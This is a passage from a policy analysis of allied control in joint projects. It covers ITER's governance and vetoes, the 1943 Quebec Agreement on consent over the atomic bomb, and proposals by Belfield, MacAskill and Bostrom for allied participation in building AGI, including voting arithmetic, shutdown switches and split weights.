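The Agreement requires an outside review of ITER's management every two years. An American firm led by William Madia, a former director of two US national laboratories, carried out the third in 2013. The Council restricted the full report to a few of its members and senior managers, but The New Yorker published a leaked summary. The reviewers wrote, "The project is in a malaise and could drift out of control."

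They found that the central organization and the agencies worked largely independently and did not see that each needed the other to succeed. According to Science, agencies in a dispute with the central managers sometimes went around them by applying pressure through their countries' delegates to the Council. The director-general was thus trying to direct agencies whose governments were his superiors.

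The reviewers also found that the Council acted only when its members were unanimous, which had a devastating effect on cost and schedule. The Agreement required only six votes out of nine for many decisions, but in practice the members allowed each other a veto on all of them. They may have hesitated to outvote a government whose factories were making parts they needed.

Nationality also affected appointments. Management and staff had to reflect the division of funding, which left the organization top-heavy. Each member supplied a deputy director-general, who ran a large department and officially represented that member. "Inefficiencies were built in with the full consent of the parties," Iotti told Science.

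The vetoes and the agencies were probably not the only causes of ITER's problems. The reviewers also called its leadership weak. *How to Manage Such a Complex Program* (Claessens 2020) quotes their complaint that an academic culture had "often led to protracted debates". A stronger director-general might have achieved more under the same rules.

### What the Council changed

The Council unanimously approved reforms in February 2014. ITER's new director-general, Bernard Bigot, took office in March 2015 on condition that he have full authority over the project. His predecessor, Motojima, had also asked the Council for more authority in a presentation in Washington in December 2013 (Motojima 2013).

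Bigot and the heads of the seven agencies formed an executive project board, which was to meet at least once a month. The Council let him make any technical decision he considered in the project's interest. If an agency head disagreed, the Council would settle the dispute quickly. Bigot could also choose most senior staff without regard to nationality, though his two deputies needed the Council's approval.

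Bigot also got a reserve fund to pay for design changes without asking the Council each time. This directly addressed the disputes over compensation, although the fund may have been too small. He thought an industrial project needed a reserve of about 20 percent of its fabrication costs, but he told Physics Today that his would be "several percent" of the cost of the components.

The reforms preserved the main sources of the members' control, which were each agency's separate legal identity and every member's veto over the total budget. But members could cooperate when it suited them. In 2016 South Korea agreed to build two of the vessel sectors originally assigned to Europe, as World Nuclear News' *In pictures* recounts, leaving Europe with five and South Korea with four.

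Pressure from the US Congress probably helped bring about the reforms. An Indian team had identified many of the same problems in 2011. In April 2014, after the Council had approved the reforms but before it had carried out most of them, Senator Dianne Feinstein threatened to remove the $150 million that the US government had requested for ITER. Later that year, a Senate subcommittee approved a provision ordering the United States to withdraw, but Congress dropped it from the final law. The Agreement did not allow any member to give notice of withdrawal until 2017, when the treaty would have been in force for ten years.

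The Senate's threat mattered because the United States paid for its share year by year and still had most of its components to deliver. Its single vote out of nine added little to the threat. Any other member with unfinished work could have made the same threat, though a European refusal to pay would have endangered a project on European soil.

### The French regulator's hold

Council decisions about safety and licensing need Europe's agreement, but the French government has more direct authority. Article 14 obliges the ITER Organization to obey French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing, despite its immunity as an international body. France is not itself a member of ITER and has no vote on the Council.

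Authority over the site brings some obligations. If French regulations change significantly after ITER's first licence application and construction costs rise materially as a result, Europe must pay the increase, unless the changes follow new international standards. When the project ends, France must take over the radioactive machine and dismantle it, using a fund that all the members pay into.

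ASN, then the French nuclear safety regulator, approved the reactor's creation in 2012 but set points at which ITER would have to stop until it had proved that the next step was safe. One came before the assembly of the tokamak. ITER asked for permission to proceed in February 2021. On 25 January 2022, ASN replied in *Demande d’engagement de l’assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l’intérieur du cryostat* (2022) that assembly could not begin.

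The regulator, ASN, was not satisfied that ITER could limit workers' exposure to radiation, and the design of the shielding was unfinished. More shielding would protect workers better but put more weight on the concrete slab that supports the reactor. In 2014 ASN had let ITER pour part of this slab on the understanding that ITER would later prove the slab could carry the finished machine. ITER's calculations did not yet include the latest changes in weight or some known defects, such as gaps between the slab and some of the pads that protect it from earthquakes.

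The first two vessel sectors, which came from South Korea, also had the wrong dimensions, so ITER could not guarantee that its planned welding method would work. ASN urged ITER not to do anything to the sectors that would be hard to reverse.

Perrier (2022), writing as ITER's head of safety in *The next step in ITER licensing*, explains that the hold prevented ITER from welding these two sectors together in the reactor pit. ITER could still prepare them and lower them into place. The members controlled the money and the components, but even a unanimous Council could not have overridden the hold, which was imposed by a regulator that had contributed neither.

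The hold is good evidence that hosting the site gives power, but not that France or Europe used that power to win a dispute with other members. ASN gave detailed technical reasons, and Europe had the most to lose from a delay because it was paying the largest share. This legal power could be more troubling if a host government used it for political ends.

It is also hard to say how much the hold delayed the project. Perrier wrote in February 2022 that it had not yet affected the assembly schedule. Later that year, ITER found defects in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields, which insulate the magnets. It had to remove a module it had already installed, according to World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*. ITER would therefore have had to stop and make repairs even if ASN had given its permission.

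ASN asked for a new application with a finalised design. ITER had planned to weld the sectors together in groups of three but, according to ITER Organization's *Machine assembly*, will now wait until all nine are in place, to reduce the risk that the metal will deform unpredictably. The change also postpones the step that ASN had stopped.

In April 2026 ASNR, which succeeded ASN as regulator, exempted ITER's vacuum vessel from French and European rules on pressure equipment, which should save time and money. In a June press release, *38th ITER Council Meeting* (ITER Organization, 2026), the Council still referred to a "proposed licensing approach" under discussion with the regulator.

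### The cost of delay and the value of a veto

ITER's managers once expected to finish the reactor in 2016. In 2024 they announced a plan for initial operation in 2035, according to NucNet. In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put the cost of Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, an increase of €4.2 billion, according to Feore (2026), in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*.

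Construction has recently gone better. ITER installed the seventh of nine vessel modules on 25 and 26 November 2026 and expects to install the last two in the second quarter of 2027. Assembly is six months ahead of the 2024 plan, according to 观察者网's *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (2026), a Chinese report on an ITER statement. The members still have the same vetoes, so vetoes need not slow the work when the members agree on what to build.

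Contributing to ITER gave members control over the project, but mostly the power to block and delay. A member that covers 9 percent of the cost can block a budget increase or hold up a component, but it cannot make the others choose a different reactor or a faster schedule.

These powers do protect a member from exclusion. The Agreement has no procedure for expelling a member, and Russia could veto an amendment that created one. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (September 2026) reported that Russia still had a role in ITER despite the EU's sanctions. Turkey had no such veto when the United States removed it from the F-35 programme.

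Europe could let Russia and China have this much power because a delay at ITER wastes Europe's money and time but does not threaten its security. The reactor is a research machine that will not produce electricity for sale, and no member can keep its results from the others. None of the seven would gain a decisive advantage by finishing it sooner or running it alone. Members would probably be much less willing to give one another vetoes over a machine that could give its owner a military or economic lead.

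## The Quebec Agreement: a British veto over the atomic bomb, 1943 to 1948

The United States once gave an ally a veto over the use of a powerful new technology, the atomic bomb. In August 1943, President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill met in Quebec and secretly agreed that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain consented in July 1945 and gave up its veto in January 1948, never having used it.

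### What Britain and Canada contributed

Britain led atomic bomb research at first. In the spring of 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, émigré physicists at Birmingham University, worked out that a moderate amount of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would make an extremely efficient explosive. A group of senior scientists, the Maud Committee, then oversaw a year of research and set out the steps needed to build a bomb. By September 1941 Britain had become the first state to decide to acquire one, according to Andrew Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*.

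Roosevelt proposed a joint project, but the British thought they were ahead and were unenthusiastic. A year later they had little left to bargain with. The Maud Committee had predicted a bomb by the end of 1943, but Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers to build even a pilot plant for separating uranium. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, told Churchill that wartime Britain could not build a full-scale plant and that its early research was "a dwindling asset". American officials soon proved him right by resisting British participation in their programme, the Manhattan Project.

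The agreement at Quebec ended this stand-off. British scientists joined the Manhattan Project under James Chadwick, who had drafted the Maud report, and Canada hosted a project laboratory in Montreal. Britain also helped obtain raw materials. In June 1944, the partners created the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium around the world, above all in the Belgian Congo. British officials also negotiated with the Indian state of Travancore over its monazite sands, a source of thorium, according to the US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* from December 1945.

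### A right of consent without a commercial share

In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Roosevelt and Churchill promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against third parties "without each other's consent". They also needed each other's consent to give third parties any information about the project.

In return, Britain agreed that the president would set the terms on which it shared any industrial or commercial advantages after the war, because the United States bore most of the cost of production. Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the president considered fair. Britain therefore had a part in decisions but no secure share of the benefits, the reverse of Japan's bargain on the space station.

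Churchill knew the terms might look too trusting. In May 1944 he wrote to his science adviser, Lord Cherwell, that Britain's association with the United States had to be permanent. He added, "I have no fear that they will maltreat us or cheat us".

The two leaders also set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington with three American members, two British and one Canadian. It would agree on the programme of work, allocate scarce materials and settle questions about what the agreement meant. The agreement set no voting rule. Canada had a seat but had not signed the agreement, and the consent clause gave it no veto.

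Scientists working in the same field could exchange research freely. Sharing information about large plants, which Britain would need to make its own bombs, required special arrangements approved by the committee.

The agreement had no end date, although its preamble referred to "the present War". In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, the two leaders agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both decided to end it. Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about this second agreement, according to Brown, and it had no effect.

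### Britain's consent in July 1945

On 30 April 1945, Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, a British member of the committee, warned London that the Americans would soon need to know Britain's views on using the bomb. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans 2009) traces the correspondence that followed, which was mostly about the proper form for giving consent. Anderson asked Churchill for comments on 2 May and received a short reply on 21 May. Anderson drafted Wilson's instructions the same day, but Churchill took until 18 June to return them with minor changes. Churchill initialled the final version at the beginning of July.

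The committee met at the Pentagon on 4 July. Wilson reported that his government agreed to use of the weapon against Japan, and the committee "took note" that the two governments had agreed, according to the US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945). Britain's consent covered any number of bombs, so the Americans did not have to ask again between bombing Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

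### A choice or a formality

The Americans followed the procedure, but this does not show that a British refusal would have stopped them. John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing, Britain's official historians, concluded that British leaders thought themselves too weak to do more than approve, and that they hoped approving readily would make the Americans more willing to continue the partnership after the war.

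Ruane's *Winston Churchill, the atomic bomb and the end of the war* calls the American request more a courtesy than recognition of an obligation. Roosevelt had died in April, and British officials learned to their dismay that his promise at Quebec did not bind his successor, Harry Truman. By June the Americans had chosen the first target on their own.

Martin Sherwin, Barton Bernstein and other historians think Churchill had his own reasons to agree to the bomb's use against Japan. In their account, he wanted Britain to share in the bomb's power after the war, mainly to counter the Soviet Union, and his support helped keep the partnership with the United States alive.

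Hymans disagrees with both groups. He takes Churchill's slow replies as a sign that the prime minister did not yet understand how much the bomb would change international politics. He also argues that Britain had its best chance to influence the Americans in 1944, when they had not yet settled their views, and that Churchill wasted it.

In March 1944, Anderson proposed that Churchill brief the War Cabinet and the military chiefs, and have officials study how to bring atomic weapons under international control. He also raised the possibility of inviting the Soviet Union to help design the system of control. Such a plan might have limited how the Allies could use the bomb against Japan. Churchill refused, and wrote "What can they do about it?" beside the request to inform more people.

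Anderson's group then arranged for the Danish physicist Niels Bohr to make the case in person. Churchill barely listened to him. Roosevelt seemed sympathetic in August, but at Hyde Park the following month he and Churchill rejected international control.

By the summer of 1945 few people in Britain could have advised Churchill to refuse consent, because he had told so few about the bomb. No Cabinet or Cabinet committee had taken part in any nuclear decision, according to *The Nuclear Certificate*. Clement Attlee, who became prime minister less than two weeks before Hiroshima, later said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon. Some who did know had doubts. Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, went to the US secretary of war on his own initiative to suggest giving Japan 48 hours' warning.

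Hymans shows that Churchill kept senior British officials from pressing their views on Washington. But Hymans too finds it hard to imagine Britain vetoing an attack that the United States was determined to make.

Churchill could have tried something milder, such as making his consent conditional on a warning to Japan. On 18 July he urged Truman to soften the demand for Japan's unconditional surrender, and Truman dismissed the idea. Britain had consented two weeks earlier without asking for anything in return. A condition might have failed as well, but Churchill never tested whether the right to consent gave Britain any influence. British consent was probably a formality by July 1945, partly because of Churchill's own actions.

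### The failure to replace the agreement

After the war, Attlee tried to make the partnership permanent. In November 1945 he, Truman and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed a short memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. The committee planned a new agreement to replace the Quebec Agreement, including its commercial clause. Brown writes that the three leaders meant to keep provisions for prior consultation on using the bomb. A right to be consulted would have been weaker than the right to consent that Britain already had.

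The new agreement never came. Arneson, then the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, describes two American objections in his memorandum *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. The United Nations Charter required members to register new agreements, and the publicity could upset the UN's talks on controlling atomic energy. The Americans also hesitated to help Britain build reactors that made plutonium, a bomb material, because Britain would be so exposed in another war.

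In April 1946 the British suggested recording the terms for cooperation in the committee's minutes instead. The Americans, with Canada's support, replied that even a minute would change the Quebec Agreement and would have to be reported to the UN.

Attlee appealed directly to Truman, arguing that Britain had given up its own atomic work during the war and was entitled to information that would help it catch up. Truman answered that "full and effective cooperation" meant only basic science, and that nobody had told him it included designs for plants. Attlee had urged King to take a strong position on the memorandum's meaning, but King declined, according to the US State Department (1946).

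That August, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act. An early version of Senator Brien McMahon's bill would have allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. But while Congress was considering it, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which helped those who wanted more secrecy. Under the final law, passing on "restricted data", whether civilian or military, could carry the death penalty.

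Congress learned of the Quebec Agreement only in 1947, after it had passed the Act, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). The Act cut off most of the information Britain wanted, but the consent clause formally remained in force.

In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly.

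### Uranium and the senators' objections

The consent clause and a second wartime arrangement, concerning uranium, alarmed members of Congress. Since July 1946 the United States and Britain had divided all newly available ore equally. Britain could not yet use its half, so it had stockpiled about 3,200 tons while the American bomb programme ran short.

In November 1947, Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper discussed both matters with Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, and James Forrestal, the defence secretary. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records that Lovett wanted to scrap the consent clause, move most of Britain's uranium to Canada and find more ore. Lovett explained that the British had wanted the clause partly because they feared reprisals if the United States used the bomb in Europe.

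Congress was about to consider the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Europe. Vandenberg said that if Lovett did not achieve these aims, he would feel obliged to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain.

Lovett brought the talks forward to keep uranium out of the congressional debate on aid, as he explained in the telegram *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, in London* (Lovett, 1947). When the committee met on 10 December, he told the British and Canadians that it was best to start afresh instead of arguing over "out-of-date and controversial texts" (US State Department, *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, 1947).

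The British negotiators arrived with Cabinet instructions not to ship any of their stockpile. Halfway through the talks they went back to London and returned ready to agree. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told a congressional committee that the Americans had persuaded the British by explaining that no Western country could feel secure if American bomb production faltered.

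### What Britain received in 1948

On 7 January 1948 the three governments adopted a *modus vivendi*, an informal working arrangement. It cancelled all their earlier atomic agreements, including the Quebec Agreement, with four exceptions. The State Department's document collection *Foreign Relations, 1948, Volume I* reproduces the text.

| Subject | Quebec Agreement (1943) | Modus vivendi (1948) |
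|---|---|---|
| Using the bomb against third parties | Only with each other's consent | No provision |
| Giving secrets to other countries | Only by mutual consent | After consultation |
| Britain's commercial benefits | On terms set by the US president | No provision |
| Sharing information | Full exchange of research in the same field; special arrangements for large plants | Agreed subjects only, within each country's laws |
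| Committee seats | US 3, Britain 2, Canada 1 | US 3, Britain 2, Canada 1 |

Each representative simply declared that his government intended to proceed on this basis, and the committee put the text in its minutes. Lovett's lawyers advised him that such an arrangement did not need the Senate's approval. The Americans thus ended the Quebec Agreement through a committee minute, though they had refused to replace it that way in 1946.

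Under the new arrangement, the United States would receive all the uranium available from the Belgian Congo for two years. If it needed more, it could draw on Britain's unallocated stock. Every three months, the committee would check the American reserve against an agreed minimum, initially 2,547 tons. If the reserve was below the minimum, the committee would set aside enough British uranium for the United States to make up the difference.

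In return, Britain kept its place in the partnership that bought uranium. The arrangement recognised its need for 2,030 tons up to the end of 1949, enough to start two reactors and hold working and reserve stocks. Britain was also freed from the wartime clause that let the American president set its commercial terms.

Britain also received technical information in nine areas. Lovett told Congress that the exchange was "heavily loaded in our favor". He may have exaggerated, since he was presenting the deal to sceptical legislators, but Arneson also reports that, because of the 1946 Act, the Americans shared less than Britain wanted.

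Britain may also have protected its Marshall aid by giving up its veto. In 1954 a member of Parliament asked Churchill whether Britain had surrendered the veto as a condition of that aid, as the book *The Vandenberg Papers* claimed. Churchill did not answer, according to Hansard (1954), the record of parliamentary debates. Forrestal's memorandum shows that Vandenberg made the threat to American officials, but not that they passed it on to the British. The British government could have guessed that the aid was at risk, since it needed the money and knew Congress had to approve it.

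Britain also got little help from Canada in the negotiations. Canadians sat with the British during the talks, but Lovett told Congress that the Canadians had "put in some good words" for the American position in London. The European members of Intelsat, by contrast, got better terms by negotiating together.

### Attlee's visit to Truman in December 1950

The question of consent came up again during the Korean War. At a press conference on 30 November 1950, Truman gave the impression that he was considering using the bomb in China. Attlee flew to Washington for talks. An American position paper predicted that he would want the United States to consult Britain before using the bomb, and probably to obtain British agreement. It recommended against making any commitment that restricted American action.

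On 7 December, Truman told Attlee that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (Jessup, 1950) records that Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman said no, because writing down a man's word would not make it any better. Brown reports that Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, had to restrain Truman from also promising to obtain British consent.

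The next day, Truman and his advisers drafted two sentences for the public communiqué, saying that he hoped he would never have to use the bomb and wanted to keep Attlee informed of developments that might change the situation. They left out the promise to consult. American officials then asked the British to remove the promise from their minutes too. The British deleted it from the copy they gave the Americans but kept it in their own files.

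Attlee had obtained a personal assurance from Truman, but the United States now officially offered Britain only information. By then Britain had more reason to want a veto than in 1943. American bombers that might carry atomic weapons had been stationed there since 1948, making Britain a likely target for Soviet retaliation, and the Americans had not told the British their plans for an air war.

### Why the veto did not last

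The veto was weak in 1945 mainly because the United States held the bombs. It made them in its own factories and dropped them from its own aircraft. If Britain had refused consent, it could have protested but would have had no physical means of stopping the attacks.

This does not explain why American officials worked so hard in 1947 to remove a clause they could have ignored. The senators evidently thought it mattered. A president who used the bomb over British objections would have broken a written promise to his closest ally, perhaps during a war in which he needed its help. So the clause probably had some political force, even though Britain had no physical control over the bomb.

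Britain's loss of leverage also follows the pattern of the obsolescing bargain. By 1945 it had handed over its research, and its scientists had helped to build the bomb. But the Americans still needed more uranium, which helps to explain why they bargained with Britain in 1947. Britain then gave up much of this leverage in the 1948 arrangement. Brown notes that when Britain later pressed for complete collaboration, the United States had already achieved its aims. In February 1950 the exposure of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British programme who had spied for the Soviet Union, ended any small chance of a joint programme.

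Secrecy weakened the agreement in both countries. Members of Congress restricted the sharing of information without knowing what Roosevelt had promised, and almost nobody in Britain could advise Churchill on how to use the veto. According to Hansard (1954), Churchill showed McMahon the text in January 1952, four years after the agreement had ended. Even if the agreement had been public, Congress might well have rejected the veto in 1943, judging by the senators' reaction in 1947.

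The lack of ratification mattered most at the end. If the Senate had approved the agreement as a treaty, Truman would have found it harder to treat it as Roosevelt's personal promise, and the three governments could hardly have cancelled it in a secret committee minute. But a treaty would not have stopped Britain from trading away its veto, as it did in 1948.

A treaty might not have covered new weapons either. In 1954 the White House and Truman both said that the Quebec Agreement had not applied to the hydrogen bomb, according to a parliamentary question recorded in Hansard (1954). The United States had developed that weapon without Britain and first tested it in November 1952, almost five years after the agreement ended.

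Britain sought influence by building its own nuclear weapons. It tested an atomic bomb in October 1952, and in July 1954 Churchill recommended building a hydrogen bomb, partly in the hope of restraining the United States. The two countries did not reach a lasting agreement to share nuclear technology until 1958, after Britain had begun to equip its bombers with atomic weapons and the first Soviet satellites had alarmed the US government.

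## Three designs for allied participation in building AGI

No group of governments is jointly building AGI. As of December 2026, private companies in the United States and China train the most capable AI models, and allies use the American models as customers. Governments do cooperate on supplies through Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply of minerals, chips, computing power and models. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, it has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union, which joined in late June 2026 after France had at first opposed it.

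Three writers have described how allies could take part in building AGI itself. Belfield (2024) suggests a US-led partnership modelled on the F-35 programme. The philosopher William MacAskill proposes an organisation based on Intelsat in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead proposes letting foreigners buy shares in AI companies.

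| Design | What allies give | What use they get | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield: partnership | Money, chips, researchers, electricity | Access to the models, perhaps with licensed copies of the weights | Nothing formally, but the US consults them |
| MacAskill: organisation | Money, goods or services, and a promise not to train the largest models alone | A share of profits, and the right to buy advanced chips and access to models | Four founders together can block major decisions |
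| Bostrom: companies | Money for shares | A share of profits | Shareholder votes, which depend on the type of share |

### Belfield: access and consultation

Belfield's partnership would bring together the US government, allied democracies and companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. He expected AI training to become too expensive for almost any company. He estimated that by 2030 the largest training run might need tens of millions of advanced chips, five gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment.

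Allies could share the cost and supply things the United States needs. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes essential chipmaking machines, and Taiwan, Japan and South Korea have other parts of the chip industry. Britain and Canada have AI researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap electricity for industry.

The partners would start with a pilot project. They would commit in advance to buying the next generation of chips, build one computing cluster and train one model. If the pilot went well, they would decide every one or two years whether to pay for a larger cluster. Chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership, which would draw in the remaining private projects without a ban.

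Belfield offers two ways for allies to use the resulting model. In the first, the partnership keeps the weights, and users in allied countries send requests to its computers. In the second, it transfers the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which can adapt the model and offer it to local users. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and sends the fuel to national power stations. Inspectors would have to check that licence holders did not copy the weights or train the model to do dangerous things.

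If the partners fell out, the United States could cut off an ally that only sends requests to the model, but an ally with the weights and enough computers could keep running it. That ally would be in much the same position as a country with F-35s in its own hangars, except that the model would need no spare parts from its maker, though it would still become outdated.

Belfield considers three ways to give allies votes: requiring consensus, giving each state one vote, or giving extra votes for financial contributions. He thinks all three risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted, so he expects the US government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting the others. This is partly a prediction about what Washington would accept.

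In his view, allies would still have influence because they could negotiate terms before joining, raise objections, or leave. Having to explain decisions to them might also make the project safer. A single leader would find it harder to take a great risk in secret, and rivals such as China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack.

An ally's threat to leave would be strongest while the partnership needed money for its next cluster, so paying in stages protects allies better than one large payment at the start. But if chipmakers sold their best chips only to the partnership, an ally that left would also lose access to those chips. The Netherlands and Taiwan could respond by threatening to withhold what they supply. An ally that contributed only money would have a much weaker threat, especially once the models earned enough to pay for the next cluster.

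### MacAskill: votes by equity

MacAskill proposes giving allies formal power over a few decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day. He calls the proposed organisation "Intelsat for AGI". His note describing it is unfinished and he does not plan to continue it. He expects many of its details to be wrong.

Five of the nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence in the Five Eyes arrangement. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which have important parts of the semiconductor industry. Other countries could buy shares and join later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make China more likely to join.

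Members would contribute money, goods or services. They would also promise not to train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations unless the organisation approved and could check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. The organisation would hire one or more companies to build models, which it would own. To attract these companies and get ahead of rivals, it would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt.

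MacAskill divides the equity, meaning the ownership shares, as follows:

- 52 percent for the United States;
- 15 percent for the other eight founders together;
- 10 percent for countries in good standing, which have agreed not to train frontier models on their own;
- 23 percent for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

Half of the 10 percent would be divided equally among countries and half in proportion to population. Suppose the organisation raises $1 trillion (an invented figure), every buyer pays the same price per share, and countries in good standing pay nothing. The United States would pay about $578 billion and the other eight founders $167 billion, or almost $21 billion each on average. Later buyers would pay about $256 billion.

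An investor would get a share of the profits in proportion to its investment, but no reserved computing time. Members would have the right to buy advanced chips, and could buy access to the models the organisation chose to make available. Countries in good standing could also buy access, and members would promise not to use AI to violate those countries' sovereignty.

MacAskill's main aim is to stop any one country from controlling superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that the first AGI project could grow into a world government without anyone planning it. MacAskill thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single democracy, because each member fears losing power to the others and will demand safeguards. He gives the United States a majority because he doubts it would join otherwise, and because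 it would probably dominate AI even more without the project.

### The voting arithmetic

The United States can win any ordinary vote alone, with 52 percent of the votes. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). MacAskill counts decisions about the AI's goals, its deployment and the release of its weights as major.

Any four founders can block a major decision, because that would leave only five. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could do it together, and so could the four semiconductor countries. But no group can pass a major decision without the United States, because everyone else combined has less than half the votes.

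The United States needs another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds. The other eight founders have 15, so the nine together can narrowly pass a decision that every other member opposes. If one founder with an average holding of 1.9 percent voted no, the remaining eight would have about 65.1 percent and would need votes from non-founders. If only the minimum of five other founders voted with the United States, the six would have about 61.4 percent on average and would need another 5.3 points.

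Only governments can vote, so if companies buy the 23 percent, the result depends on whether those shares still count towards the total. If they do, the United States has 52 percent and needs other governments' votes to reach two-thirds. If they do not, it has 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and reaches two-thirds by itself. Under the same rule, it would reach exactly two-thirds if companies bought only 22 percent, because it would have 52 of the remaining 78 votes.

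It is also unclear whether the 10 percent for countries in good standing carries votes. MacAskill says that votes follow equity, but he restricts the governing board to countries that invested more than 1 percent of the total, and he lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. If the 10 percent carries no votes, the American share of the votes could rise further.

| Who can vote | Total votes counted | US share | Other founders' share | Can the US reach two-thirds alone? |
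|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shareholders, with governments buying the 23% | 100 | 52.0% | 15.0% | No |
| Companies buy the 23%, but it stays in the total | 100 | 52.0% | 15.0% | No |
| Companies buy the 23%, and it leaves the total | 77 | 67.5% | 19.5% | Yes |
| The 10% also leaves the total | 67 | 77.6% | 22.4% | Yes |

The same problem could arise on the first day, before anyone has bought any of the 23 percent, unless unsold shares count towards the total.

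In the last two cases, only the rule about six founders restrains the United States. MacAskill's draft treaty omits that rule and doesn't specify whether non-voting shares count toward the total. Under its wording, major decisions, including amendments to the treaty, need only two-thirds of the vote, so the United States might be able to rewrite the allies' rights on its own.

The omission may be an oversight in a rough draft, and a sentence requiring six founders would fix it. Intelsat's 1964 rule, which required 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, would also work. Under that rule, a country with 67.5 percent of the votes would still need 80 percent.

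The draft's longer list of major decisions includes which company builds AGI, who gets its intellectual property, which countries may join and which are in good standing. Starting and pausing training runs are not on the list, so the United States could decide both alone. The founders would have some influence over training through a safety policy, which needs two-thirds of the vote. Deploying a model is a major decision, but the draft does not specify whether using an already deployed model for military purposes requires another vote.

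MacAskill calls all of this an interim arrangement. Members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of the creation of AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. Intelsat's members also renegotiated their interim terms, but the United States still needed their cooperation then. It might need allies much less five years after building AGI.

### Shutdown switches and divided weights

A vote would not help the allies if the United States took over the data centres after creating AGI. MacAskill therefore adds two physical safeguards that are not in his draft treaty. Half the project's computing capacity would be in founding countries other than the United States, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, so that nobody could use them without the agreement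 of six founders.

MacAskill does not say whether one founder could use the switches alone. If one could, New Zealand could stop the entire project. Bostrom describes a version that avoids this, in which several countries each hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular signed messages to the data centres. The computers keep working only while enough of these messages arrive.

Suppose nine countries hold keys and want any six of them to be able to stop the computers. They set the minimum at four messages. If five countries stop sending, four messages still arrive and work continues, but if a sixth stops, only three arrive and the computers shut down. Each country takes part in a shutdown by withholding its messages, so it does not need access to a switch inside an American building. However, the builders would have to make it very hard for the host to remove the mechanism from its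 own machines.

A footnote in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a forum version of MacAskill's note, suggests Shamir's secret sharing for the weights. This method divides a secret among several holders so that a chosen number of them can recover it together, while any smaller group learns nothing about it.

In a simple case, any two of three countries can recover the number 7. A trusted person or machine draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives each country one point: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. A single point could belong to a line that crosses the axis anywhere, so one country alone cannot find the number. To require six countries out of nine, the method uses a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems replace ordinary arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number.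 The founders would probably split the short key that unlocks the weights rather than the weights themselves, because each share is as long as the secret.

Under this safeguard, each founder counts equally, regardless of how many votes it has. The United States could not unlock the weights without five allies, but six allies could unlock them without the United States. With half of the computing capacity on their territory, they might then be able to run the model, though the United States would surely notice. One solution would be to require an American share of the key plus shares from five of the other eight founders.

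Computers normally need the weights in usable form to train or run a model, so whoever controls the machines at that moment may be able to copy the weights. Changing the key afterwards would not affect the copy. Dividing the weights therefore protects a stored model much better than one in daily use, unless the chips can prevent copying. MacAskill includes the measure only "if technically feasible".

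The two safeguards work better together. Switches can stop the project's own computers, but not a stolen copy running on computers elsewhere. Dividing the weights makes it harder to steal a copy.

In a separate proposal for controlling chips, Belfield suggests requiring several parties to approve a training run cryptographically before the chips would start, which he compares to "distributing a veto". He intends this to make smuggled chips useless and does not include it in his allied partnership. If the partnership adopted it, allies could block a training run in advance, which they cannot do under either his design or MacAskill's voting rules.

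### Bostrom: votes and protections for shareholders

Bostrom would build on the existing system of private companies. In his main example, one publicly traded American company leads the development of AGI, and people, investment funds and governments around the world buy its shares. He also allows for several competing companies.

Some of this was already available on the market when he wrote in June 2025. Anyone could buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, although a few people held controlling stakes. Large investors from friendly countries could probably negotiate to buy into OpenAI and Anthropic, which were then private.

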